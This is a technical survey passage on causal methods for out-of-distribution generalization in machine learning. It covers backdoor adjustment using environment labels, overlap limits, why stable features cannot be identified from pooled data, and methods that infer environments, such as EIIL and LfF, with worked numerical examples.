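IRM uses environment labels to search for features with a stable relation to the label $Y$. Another approach keeps the input $X$ as it is and uses the environment labels to remove the part of the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ that the environment $E$ creates. It applies when $E$ causes both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ also causes $Y$. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting who likes basketball in a social network. At a university, most people are young and many play basketball, so having young friends predicts liking basketball, but it may not on LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues have to infer the environment, but the calculation is simplest when someone has recorded it.

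Because of the arrow from $E$ to $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ can differ between environments, which invariant learning normally rules out. The adjustment requires only a different part of modularity, that replacing the equation for $X$ leaves the equations for $E$ and $Y$ unchanged.

### Deriving the adjustment

The intervention $do(X = x)$ deletes the arrow from $E$ to $X$. Write $P_m$ for probabilities in the modified model. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the result in four steps:

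$$\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid do(x)) &= P_m(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_e P_m(y \mid x, e)\, P_m(e \mid x) \\
&= \sum_e P_m(y \mid x, e)\, P_m(e) \\
&= \sum_e P(y \mid x, e)\, P(e).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line defines the intervention, and the second splits the probability by environment. The third holds because $E$ and $X$ are independent in the modified model, where the only remaining path between them has a collider at $Y$. The fourth holds because the intervention changes neither how common each environment is nor how $Y$ responds to $X$ and $E$.

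The last line is the backdoor adjustment. Ordinary prediction uses

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_e P(y \mid x, e)\, P(e \mid x),$$

which differs only in the weights. Observing $x$ is evidence about the environment, so ordinary prediction gives more weight to environments where $x$ is common. Setting $x$ provides no such evidence.

For example, suppose two environments, $E = 0$ and $E = 1$, are equally common. The probability that $X = 1$ is 0.9 when $E = 1$ and 0.1 when $E = 0$, and $P(Y = 1 \mid X, E) = 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5E$.

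| | Weight on $E=1$ | Weight on $E=0$ | Probability that $Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe $X=1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$ |
| Observe $X=0$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.25$ |
| $do(X=1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$ |
| $do(X=0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$ |

The observed difference is 0.5, but the effect of $X$ is only 0.1. The other 0.4 comes from what $X$ reveals about the environment.

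Adjustment can reverse the sign of a difference. In a drug example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 78% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not take it. But men recovered more often than women, and most of the patients who took the drug were women. After adjustment for sex, the recovery rates are 83% with the drug and 78% without it.

Weighting every example by $1/P(x \mid e)$ gives the same result and makes $X$ and $E$ independent in the weighted population. Among 1,000 examples from the two environments above, about 450 have $X = 1$ and $E = 1$, and about 50 have $X = 1$ and $E = 0$. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 10, compared with 1.1 for each of the 450, so the two groups count equally. This makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error for $X = 1$ from 0.019 without adjustment to about 0.034. It would be about 0.10 if the small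 group had only five examples.

### What the formula needs

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) lists two conditions under which the formula works for any form of the equations when $E$ is recorded. First, $E$ must block every backdoor path, meaning every path between $X$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X$. Second, every value of $X$ must be possible in every environment, a condition known as positivity or overlap.

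A hospital label may fail the first condition. Severe illness makes a bedside X-ray more likely and can also influence the radiologist's report, which supplies the image's label. Severity then connects the image to its label within each hospital, and adjusting for the hospital does not remove this connection. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) includes two kinds of confounder in its graph. Some, such as artistic style, differ between environments, and environment labels help only with these. Others are the same in every environment. Most elephants are grey, for example, so a model may mistake a grey dog for an elephant.

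$X$ must also not cause the recorded variable. If the environment label were the ward doctors chose after seeing a patient's X-ray, adjusting for it could block part of the effect of $X$ or create a new spurious correlation.

### When images from different environments never overlap

Overlap is easy to achieve for a single yes-or-no feature but hard for images. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, prepared mammograms from three datasets in the same way and passed them through a fixed network trained on mammograms. A linear classifier on the network's output correctly identified the source of 99.7%, 98.8% and 100% of the images from the three datasets. This accuracy is partly unsurprising, because one dataset consists of scanned film and the others of digital images. The datasets also differ in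 how many patients have cancer, but that can hardly explain such accuracy, because the same network was only moderately good at detecting suspicious images (AUC 0.737). *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise found that the source of an image could be identified almost perfectly among four chest X-ray datasets.

If an image $x$ occurs only in environment 1, there are no data on $P(Y \mid x, E = 0)$, but the formula still gives this quantity a weight of $P(E = 0)$. D'Amour shows that only bounds remain. The unknown probability can be anything from 0 to 1, so

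$$P(E{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1 \mid do(x)) \;\le\; P(E{=}1)\,P(Y{=}1 \mid x) + P(E{=}0).$$

Suppose that in the numerical example $X$ were always 1 in environment 1 and always 0 in environment 0. We would observe $Y = 1$ in 80% of cases with $X = 1$ and in 20% of cases with $X = 0$. The probability that $Y = 1$ could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 under $do(X = 1)$, and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 under $do(X = 0)$. The effect of $X$ could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8, so even its sign is unknown, however large the sample. With $k$ equally common environments and no overlap, the interval for the probability under $do(X = x)$ has width $1 - 1/k$ for each value $x$, so it widens as environments are added.

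This problem is typical of inputs with many dimensions. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that if nobody's measurements make it nearly certain which of two groups they belong to, then in several settings the average difference between the groups' measurements must shrink to zero as the number of measurements grows. If the groups are two hospitals and the measurements are pixels, the hospitals' images would have to be almost the same on average.

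A fitted model will still produce a number for $P(Y \mid x, E = 0)$, but that number comes from the model's form, not from data. Pooling may not help in such cases. In the mammogram study, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues added cancer cases from the two other datasets to training data from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, and AUC on the programme's own images fell from 0.737 to 0.620. All the added images were positive, so a model could classify them by recognizing their source alone. Adjustment would require knowing how often images like the added ones are positive in the screening programme, where such images hardly ever occur.

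### Adjustment in text classifiers

Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, turn the formula into a prediction method. They fit a logistic regression to the words of each text and its recorded confounder. For a new text, whose confounder is unknown, they compute a prediction for each possible value of the confounder and average the predictions, weighting each by how often that value occurs in the training data.

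In one experiment, they predicted from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the relation between gender and city by choosing which users to include. A version with a stronger adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression when this relation differed greatly between training and test data, but about 2 points less accurate when it stayed the same.

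*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to clinical notes from two sources, a medical centre in Washington state and a database of intensive-care patients. The task was to detect drug abuse, which appeared in 50% of the training notes from the first source and 20% of those from the second. When most positive test notes came from the second source, adjustment improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, by up to 0.06. When the first source's share of positive notes rose instead, adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02, probably because the first source's writing style was still a useful clue.

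The averaging step cannot produce these gains. The logistic regression adds a fixed amount to a note's score for each source, so a note that ranks above another for one source also ranks above it for the other, and after averaging. The gains must come from training. When the source is a separate feature, the model puts less weight on words that merely indicate the source.

Adjustment still helps with better text representations. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the outputs of two pretrained language models, Sentence-BERT and Llama 2, in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*. In one setting with Sentence-BERT, adjustment reduced the slope of performance against the size of the shift from 0.035 to 0.005. The benefit was smaller for Llama 2, whose performance fell less without adjustment.

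Adjustment works poorly when the confounder determines the label in training. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of Canadian politicians from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. In the first parliament, every Liberal was in government and every Conservative in opposition, and in the second these roles were reversed. With only five training examples from the second parliament, discarding most of the old data and training on a balanced subset worked better than adjustment. Adjustment overtook this approach at about 58 examples.

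### When the label causes the input

If $Y$ causes $X$ and $X$ has no effect on $Y$, intervening on $X$ cuts the arrow from $Y$ to $X$, and

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = P(Y).$$

Editing a photograph of a retina to show damaged blood vessels does not change whether the patient has diabetes. The distribution of diabetes under an intervention on the image is therefore the same for every image, which makes it useless for diagnosis even though the observed image is informative.

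The adjustment formula gives a different answer here because $E$ cannot block the direct arrow from $Y$ to $X$. For example, if a sign matches the disease 75% of the time and two equally common clinics have base rates of 10% and 90%, the formula gives a disease probability of 0.61 with the sign and 0.39 without it. The correct interventional probability is 0.5 in both cases. The formula's values may still be useful for prediction, but they are not causal effects. Landeiro and Culotta acknowledge that the label may generate the text, and they present their method as a way to get robust predictions, not causal conclusions.

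The direction of the arrow between image and label depends on what the label records. If it records what an annotator saw in the image, the image causes the label. If it records a biopsy result, the disease behind that result causes the image.

### The right contrast at the wrong level

When $E$ affects $Y$ directly, the adjusted predictor can give the right contrast between $X = 1$ and $X = 0$ but the wrong probabilities within each environment. In the numerical example, it predicts 0.55 for $X = 1$ and 0.45 for $X = 0$. The true values are 0.8 and 0.7 in environment 1, and 0.3 and 0.2 in environment 0. Every prediction is therefore off by 0.25, even though the predicted difference of 0.1 is correct in both environments.

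This adds $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ to the mean squared error in any mixture of the two environments. The ordinary predictor, which predicts 0.75 and 0.25, is wrong by only 0.05 in the common cases and by 0.45 in the rare ones, which adds 0.0225 on average in the training data. If $X = 1$ became rare in environment 1 and common in environment 0, this average would rise to 0.1825. Adjustment therefore reduces accuracy as long as the relation between $X$ and $E$ stays the same, but protects against a large loss if it reverses.

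If the environment is known at prediction time, the prediction should be $P(Y \mid X, E)$, without averaging over environments. In a new environment, a few labelled examples could show how far to raise or lower all the predictions. But the adjusted contrast is right for every environment only if $X$ has the same effect in all of them. If $X$ raised the probability of $Y = 1$ by 0.25 in one environment and lowered it by 0.05 in the other, the adjusted contrast would still be 0.1, which is wrong for both.

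### Intervening on the whole input or on its spurious part

The input usually contains a part $X_1$ that is worth using and a spurious part $X_2$. Suppose $X_1$ plays the role of $X$ in the numerical example, and $X_2$ is a background that always identifies the environment but has no effect on $Y$. Intervening on the whole input gives 0.55 and 0.45, whatever the background. Intervening only on the background, for example by pasting each object onto a random one, makes $X_2$ useless for prediction but preserves the correlation between $X_1$ and $E$. The best predictor is then $P(Y \mid X_1)$, which gives 0.75 and 0.25.

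How these two interventions relate to the invariant predictor depends on the graph:

| Graph | Intervene on the whole input | Intervene only on $X_2$ and predict from $X_1$ | Is either one invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to Y$, and $E$ affects $Y$ only through $X_1$ | $P(Y \mid x_1)$ | $P(Y \mid x_1)$ | both, and they are equal |
| $X_1 \to Y$, and $E$ also affects $Y$ directly | $\sum_e P(Y \mid x_1, e)P(e)$ | $P(Y \mid x_1)$ | neither matches every environment |
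| $Y \to X_1$ | $P(Y)$ | $P(Y \mid x_1)$ | the second, if the base rate is constant |

In the first row, adjustment changes nothing if the predictor uses only $X_1$, because $P(Y \mid x_1, e)$ is the same for every $e$ and the weights don't matter. Zuo and Wang cite another result for this case. If the noise in $Y$ is additive, the mean of $Y$ under an intervention on its direct causes has the lowest worst-case squared error over all shifts that leave the mechanism for $Y$ unchanged. This result does not apply in the second row, because the environment changes that mechanism.

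Separating the two parts would also ease the overlap problem. In the example, the whole input always reveals the environment, but both values of $X_1$ occur in both environments. Since $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$, overlap in $X_1$ is enough. But one would already have to know which part of the input is $X_1$, and finding that part is the purpose of invariant learning.

Research on the effects of text has a similar problem. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) studies the effect of one attribute of a text, such as politeness. The full text determines whether it is polite, so conditioning on all of it to adjust for the rest of the text leaves no overlap. Gui and Veitch learn a representation that keeps the confounding information, such as topic, and drops whatever predicts only the attribute.

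*Learning Domain Invariant Representations for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2021) tries to separate the two for images of people. Its method intervenes on one learned part of the image and averages over another that represents factors such as camera view and lighting. The paper acknowledges that both parts are hard to learn, and that listing all the factors that differ between environments is almost impossible.

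## Why the stable features cannot be found from pooled data

Invariant causal prediction, IRM and backdoor adjustment all use a record of which environment each example came from. Without that record, one sees only the pooled distribution

$$P(X, Y) = \sum_e \alpha_e P_e(X, Y),$$

where $\alpha_e$ is the share of examples from environment $e$. An average does not determine the numbers behind it. If a feature matches the label in 85% of the pool, it could match 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, or 70% and 100%, or 85% in both. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that the pool can also leave open which feature is the stable one.

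### Two processes with the same pooled data

Their example has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$, each equal to 0 or 1. There are two equally common environments, and two processes that could have produced the data:

- **Process A.** $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ matches it 75% of the time. $X_2$ matches $Y$ 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- **Process B.** $X_2$ is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ matches it 85% of the time. $X_1$ matches $Y$ 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

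So $X_1$ is the invariant feature in process A and the spurious one in process B. Within each environment, the two features' errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply. In environment 1 of process A, for example, both features match the label with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

| | Both match $Y$ | Only $X_1$ matches | Only $X_2$ matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
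| A, environment 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| A, environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| **A, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| B, environment 1 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| B, environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| **B, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

The pooled rows are identical. They determine the whole joint distribution, because both values of $Y$ are equally common and errors are equally frequent for both.

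Environment labels would make the two processes easy to tell apart, whereas no number of examples would be enough without them. The rate at which $X_1$ matches $Y$, found by adding the first two columns, is 75% in both environments of process A but 80% and 70% in those of process B. With 400 examples from each environment, the difference between 80% and 90% for $X_2$ in process A is about four standard errors.

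An algorithm given only the pooled data behaves the same way under both processes. If it picks $X_1$, it fails under process B, and if it picks $X_2$, it fails under process A. An algorithm that picks $X_1$ with probability $p$ is right with probability $p$ under A and $1 - p$ under B, so choosing at random only divides the failures between the two processes. ERM follows $X_2$ because $X_2$ is right more often when the two features disagree (0.2125 compared with 0.1125), but this choice is correct only under process B.

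### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to pooled data from SCMs in general. As before, $X_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the invariant features, here the direct causes of the label, and $X_{\text{sp}}$ for the spurious ones. The theorem requires $P(X_{\text{sp}}, Y) \neq 0$, which presumably means that the spurious features are related to the label. Under this condition, another SCM generates the same $P(X, Y)$, but its invariant features include at least one feature from $X_{\text{sp}}$.

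The proof constructs the second SCM. With one feature of each kind, it works as follows:

1. Draw the spurious feature from its pooled distribution and treat it as the cause.
2. Draw a noise term $\eta_1$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and set $Y$ to the smallest value $y$ for which $P(Y \le y \mid X_{\text{sp}}) \ge \eta_1$.
3. Draw a second uniform noise term $\eta_2$ and generate the old invariant feature from $Y$ and $X_{\text{sp}}$ in the same way.

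Step 2 turns uniform noise into a label with the right conditional distribution. In the two-feature example, if $X_2 = 1$, it sets $Y = 0$ when $\eta_1 \le 0.15$ and $Y = 1$ otherwise, which is the label's equation in process B. The three steps together produce the distribution

$$P(X_{\text{sp}})\, P(Y \mid X_{\text{sp}})\, P(X_{\text{inv}} \mid Y, X_{\text{sp}}),$$

which equals the original joint distribution by the chain rule of probability. If there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges one of them for the spurious features and keeps the rest.

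This construction matches the pooled distribution but does not supply environments in which the new cause is stable and the old one is not. To add them, let $\eta_2$ be uniform between 0 and 1/2 in one environment and between 1/2 and 1 in another, with both environments equally common. In the pool, $\eta_2$ is still uniform between 0 and 1, so the pooled data stay the same. The label's equation and noise are the same in both environments, but the old invariant feature's relation to the label now differs between them. In the two-feature example, $X_1 = 1$ never occurs with $Y = 0$ in the first environment, but it occurs in half of the cases with $Y = 0$ in the second.

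### What narrower assumptions can identify

The theorem allows equations of any form, with noise that enters them in any way, so it does not rule out identification in a narrower class of models. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews several classes in which ordinary data, without environments, determine which of two variables is the cause. One class has linear equations with non-Gaussian noise. Another has additive noise, $Y = f(X) + N$ with $N$ independent of $X$, where $f$ can be nonlinear.

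For example, let $X$ and $N$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let $Y = X + N$. For every value of $X$, the possible values of $Y$ cover an interval of length 2. But $Y = 0$ is compatible with any $X$ between −1 and 1, while $Y = 1.8$ requires $X$ to be at least 0.8. The spread of $X$ therefore depends on $Y$, so no equation of the form $X = g(Y) + N'$ with $N'$ independent of $Y$ fits the data. The construction in the theorem still gives a model in which $Y$ causes $X$, but the effect of its noise changes with $Y$, which the additive-noise assumption forbids.

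Pooling does not spoil this test if the label's equation and noise distribution are the same in every environment, because the noise is then independent of the causes in the pooled data too. But the test fails for linear equations with normal noise, as in the earlier pair of indistinguishable models. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) likewise argues that a single environment may be enough to identify the stable predictor if one assumes that it belongs to a restricted class of functions and checks candidates against a much larger class.

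Hidden environments can also leave evidence in the pooled data. Suppose process A had two spurious features, each matching the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2, with independent errors within each environment. Both would match in $(0.64 + 0.81)/2 = 72.5\%$ of the pool, slightly more than the $0.85^2 = 72.25\%$ expected if their errors were also independent in the pool. If we assume independence within environments, we could treat the excess as evidence of a hidden environment, although we would need about 10,000 examples for it to reach two standard errors. Without that assumption, a direct link between the two features explains the excess just as well.

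### Coloured digits with the roles reversed

Colored MNIST follows process A, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. Lin and colleagues built a second data set, MCOLOR, that follows process B, so colour is the stable feature and shape is the spurious one. In the test environment of both data sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that do not use environment labels. EIIL infers environments with the help of an ordinarily trained model and then looks for invariance across them. LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The table gives accuracies in percent, with a network trained on the stable feature alone for comparison:

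| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| IRM with environment labels | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |

EIIL relies on shape in both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. It does as well as IRM on Colored MNIST, but shape is the wrong feature in MCOLOR, so its result on Colored MNIST does not show that environment labels are unnecessary. ERM and LfF rely mainly on colour in both data sets, so they do well only on MCOLOR. Only IRM, which uses the environment labels, relies on a different feature in each data set. Each of the three methods without environment labels has nearly the same training accuracy on the two data sets, as one would expect if the pooled data are equivalent.

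Digits are defined by their shape, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. For a program that has to tell whether a traffic light is red or green, colour would be the right feature and the shape of the housing could be spurious.

### Two-piece graphs

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in data where each input is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The aim is to find the subgraph (part of the graph) that has a stable relation to the label.

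The two-piece graph is a simple case. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One piece, $G_c$, indicates the wrong label with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment. The other piece, $G_s$, indicates the wrong label with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. The two pieces are then joined at random. An environment is therefore defined by the pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$.

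Pooling the environments $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$ in equal amounts gives $(0.2, 0.2)$. Pooling $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.2)$ in equal amounts gives the same result, but here the first piece is the unstable one. Chen and colleagues conclude in Proposition 3.4 that two sets of training environments can have the same joint distribution of graphs and labels, and that any learning algorithm then fails on at least one of them.

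In the example of Lin and colleagues, the arrows between the features and the label point in different directions in processes A and B, so an assumption that identifies the direction of causation could in principle separate such models. But in a two-piece graph, the label generates both pieces, whichever one is stable, so knowing the direction of the arrows does not help.

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make the problem solvable. Variation sufficiency requires each spurious subgraph's relation to the label to differ between at least two training environments. Methods with environment labels also need this diversity. Variation consistency requires the same one of $G_c$ and $G_s$ to be more strongly related to the label in every training environment. It excludes the pair $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.3)$, where $G_s$ is more reliable than $G_c$ in the first environment and less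 reliable in the second.

Variation consistency alone does not resolve the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although the GALA paper states that it resolves this one too. $X_2$ matches the label more often than $X_1$ in all four environments of the example, so processes A and B both satisfy the assumption and still produce the same pool. Telling them apart also requires knowing whether the stronger feature is stable or spurious, or making some other assumption. The guarantee for GALA, the method the paper proposes, adds a condition on how the training data can be split.

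### Why generating new environments does not help

If no environments are recorded, or too few are, one might try to create new ones. Two methods for graph data, DIR and GREA, do this by splitting each graph into a part they estimate to be stable and a remainder. They then combine the stable part of one graph with the remainder of another and give the new graph the first graph's label.

This works if the split is correct, but the split is what one is trying to learn. Suppose the training environments are $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, which pool to $(0.25, 0.15)$. The spurious piece is the better predictor, so a model could easily mistake it for the stable one. In the generated graphs, the supposedly stable piece keeps its relation to the label, while the other piece comes from a random graph and is wrong half the time:

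| Data | Error rate of $G_c$ (truly stable) | Error rate of $G_s$ (spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 25% | 15% |
| Generated with the correct split | 25% | 50% |
| Generated with the split reversed | 50% | 15% |

The last row is Proposition 3.2 of Chen and colleagues. If the split is reversed, a method that compares the pooled data with the generated data finds that $G_s$ is perfectly stable and $G_c$ is not. The generated environment makes whichever split produced it look correct, even when that split is wrong.

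In their experiments, the graphs had three classes, and the spurious piece carried no information about the label in the test data. When the stable piece was the better predictor in training (its agreement with the label was 0.8, and the spurious piece's was 0.6), GREA reached 82.9% accuracy and a network of the same design trained by ERM reached 83.8%. When the spurious piece was the better predictor (0.9, compared with 0.7 for the stable piece), GREA reached 39.0% and ERM 38.3%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The generated environments made little difference in either case. They did not do the additional harm that the proposition allows, perhaps because ERM already relied so heavily on the spurious piece.

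### Similar results for hidden sources

Researchers on independent component analysis (ICA) met this obstacle decades earlier. ICA tries to recover independent sources from observed mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why this is impossible if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. Take two observed variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace $x_2$ by its rank among all cases with the same $x_1$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

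$$z = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

For continuous variables, $z$ is uniform whatever the value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ and $z$ are independent. They therefore qualify as the sources even if the true sources are quite different. Darmois published this construction in 1952. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that taking the variables in another order gives a different solution. Lin and colleagues use the inverse transformation to turn uniform noise into a variable with a given conditional distribution. They also get a second model by changing which variable comes first.

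Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Disentanglement is the attempt to learn a representation in which each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor, such as the position or colour of an object. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, although each mixes both factors. They showed that such mixing is possible for any independent factors with a probability density, so no method that uses only the images can determine which set of factors is the original.

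They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. They leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. They advise stating assumptions about that structure openly, and Lin and colleagues advise the same for the assumptions behind invariant learning.

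Invariant learning only has to find the stable features, which is easier than recovering every source, but pooled data are not enough even for that. In the two-feature example, both features are observed directly, so nothing needs to be unmixed, yet the data still do not determine which one is stable.

ICA becomes solvable if one restricts the mixing, for instance to linear functions of non-Gaussian sources, or observes something besides the mixed data. Suppose the data come in known segments, such as time periods or different patients, and the distributions of the sources change between segments. The recovered sources must then be independent within every segment, which is a much stronger requirement than independence in the pooled data. One simple proof reviewed by Hyvärinen and colleagues requires more segments than sources and enough variation between the segments. *Nonlinear ICA Using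 Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) requires the additional observed variable to have a strong and diverse effect on the sources, much as IRM requires diverse environments.

The order of the observations can sometimes replace known segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite identifiability results for hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state persists for a while and then changes, so neighbouring observations carry information about it. Shuffling the examples, as the makers of MNIST did, destroys this information.

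## Methods that infer environments from the data

Several methods try to replace missing environment labels with pseudo-environments, which are groups of examples formed by an algorithm. Because two different processes can produce the same pooled data, every such method needs an assumption about how spurious features differ from stable ones. These methods usually assume either that networks learn spurious features first or that the relation between spurious features and the label varies most.

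### Splitting the data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL, which has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data, usually by ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the examples into two groups across which it violates invariance as strongly as possible.
3. Train a new model with IRM, or another method that needs environments, using the two groups as environments.

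For step 2, let $q_i(e)$ be the probability of assigning example $i$ to group $e$. EIIL chooses these probabilities to maximize the penalty that IRMv1 would minimize:

$$\max_q \sum_e \left( \frac{d}{dw}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i\big) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 .$$

As in IRMv1, the derivative measures how scaling up the model's scores changes the loss. With two classes and the logistic loss, scaling up lowers the loss on every example the model classifies correctly and raises it on every example it gets wrong. These effects partly cancel in a group that contains both, so the penalty is largest when one group contains all the correct predictions and the other contains all the mistakes.

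Creager and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that if the reference model uses only a spurious feature $Z$, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples with $Y = Z$ in one group and those with $Y \neq Z$ in the other. This split can be more informative than real environment labels. In Colored MNIST, the probability of a given label for a given colour differs by only 0.1 between the two training environments, but by 1, the maximum, between the two groups of the split.

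EIIL with a reference model trained by ERM reached 68.4% accuracy in the test environment of Colored MNIST, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the recorded environments. On the waterbird images, Creager and colleagues minimized the worst loss over the inferred groups, which raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when the true groups were known. They trained the reference model for only one pass through these images because longer training worked less well. They suspect that a network relies mostly on the background early in training. A fully trained network also classifies every training image correctly, so it makes no mistakes from which to infer groups.

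### When the reference model relies on the stable feature

The pooled data from the counterexample of Lin and colleagues show how much depends on the reference model. In that pool, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time, $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. EIIL produces these groups:

| Reference model follows | Group | Share of data | $X_1$ matches $Y$ | $X_2$ matches $Y$ |
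|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | correct | 85% | 75% | 100% |
| $X_2$ | mistakes | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| $X_1$ | correct | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| $X_1$ | mistakes | 25% | 0% | 85% |

If the reference model follows $X_2$, $X_1$ looks perfectly stable across the groups, and if it follows $X_1$, $X_2$ does. EIIL therefore keeps the feature that the reference model did not use. ERM follows $X_2$ in this pool, so EIIL selects $X_1$, which is right under process A and wrong under process B. This explains why EIIL failed on MCOLOR, where colour was the stable feature.

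Creager and colleagues saw the same dependence when they varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the training images, so shape becomes the better predictor when fewer than 15% of the labels are wrong. EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% were wrong. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. EIIL worked at every noise level when they replaced the reference model with one programmed to use only colour, but programming that model requires knowing which feature is spurious.

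Even with the right reference model, the stable feature looks stable only if its errors are unrelated to those of the spurious feature. Suppose both features are wrong together in 6% of the pool, instead of the 3.75% expected from independent errors, because some images are hard to read in every respect. If the reference model follows $X_2$, $X_1$ matches the label in 78% of the examples the model classifies correctly but only 60% of those it gets wrong. Grouping by recorded hospital or year would not cause this problem, because the label does not influence either. EIIL uses the labels to form its groups, so the grouping can change the relation between the label and its causes.

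### Giving the mistakes more weight

Some related methods treat a biased model's mistakes as a minority group and give them more weight, without testing for invariance. Just Train Twice trains a model by ERM, then trains a second model with a larger weight on the examples the first one got wrong. LfF trains a biased model and a main model together, and weights each example by comparing their losses on it. Both methods assume that the biased model relies on the spurious feature, so that its mistakes are the examples where this feature predicts the wrong label.

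If the biased model follows $X_2$ in the pool above, giving each of its mistakes about 5.7 times the weight of a correct prediction makes $X_2$ useless for prediction, while $X_1$ still matches the label 75% of the time. But if each mistake gets more than 17 times the weight, the most accurate simple rule is to predict the opposite of $X_2$.

LfF behaved this way when Creager and colleagues ran it on Colored MNIST with its default setting. It scored 15.0% in training and 90.0% in the test environment, the scores one would get by predicting the opposite of what the colour indicates. Even a perfect shape classifier could reach only 75%. With a setting that made the biased model's loss close to the standard one, the test score was 30.6%.

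Weighting also accounts for much of EIIL's success in one experiment. Creager and colleagues altered a census data set so that sex and race predicted income in opposite ways in training and testing. IRM gives both groups equal weight, so each example in the smaller group counts for more. With this weighting but no invariance penalty, test accuracy was 69.2%. Adding the penalty raised it to 79.8%. IRM with randomly assigned groups reached 17.6%.

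### Alternating between clustering and invariant learning

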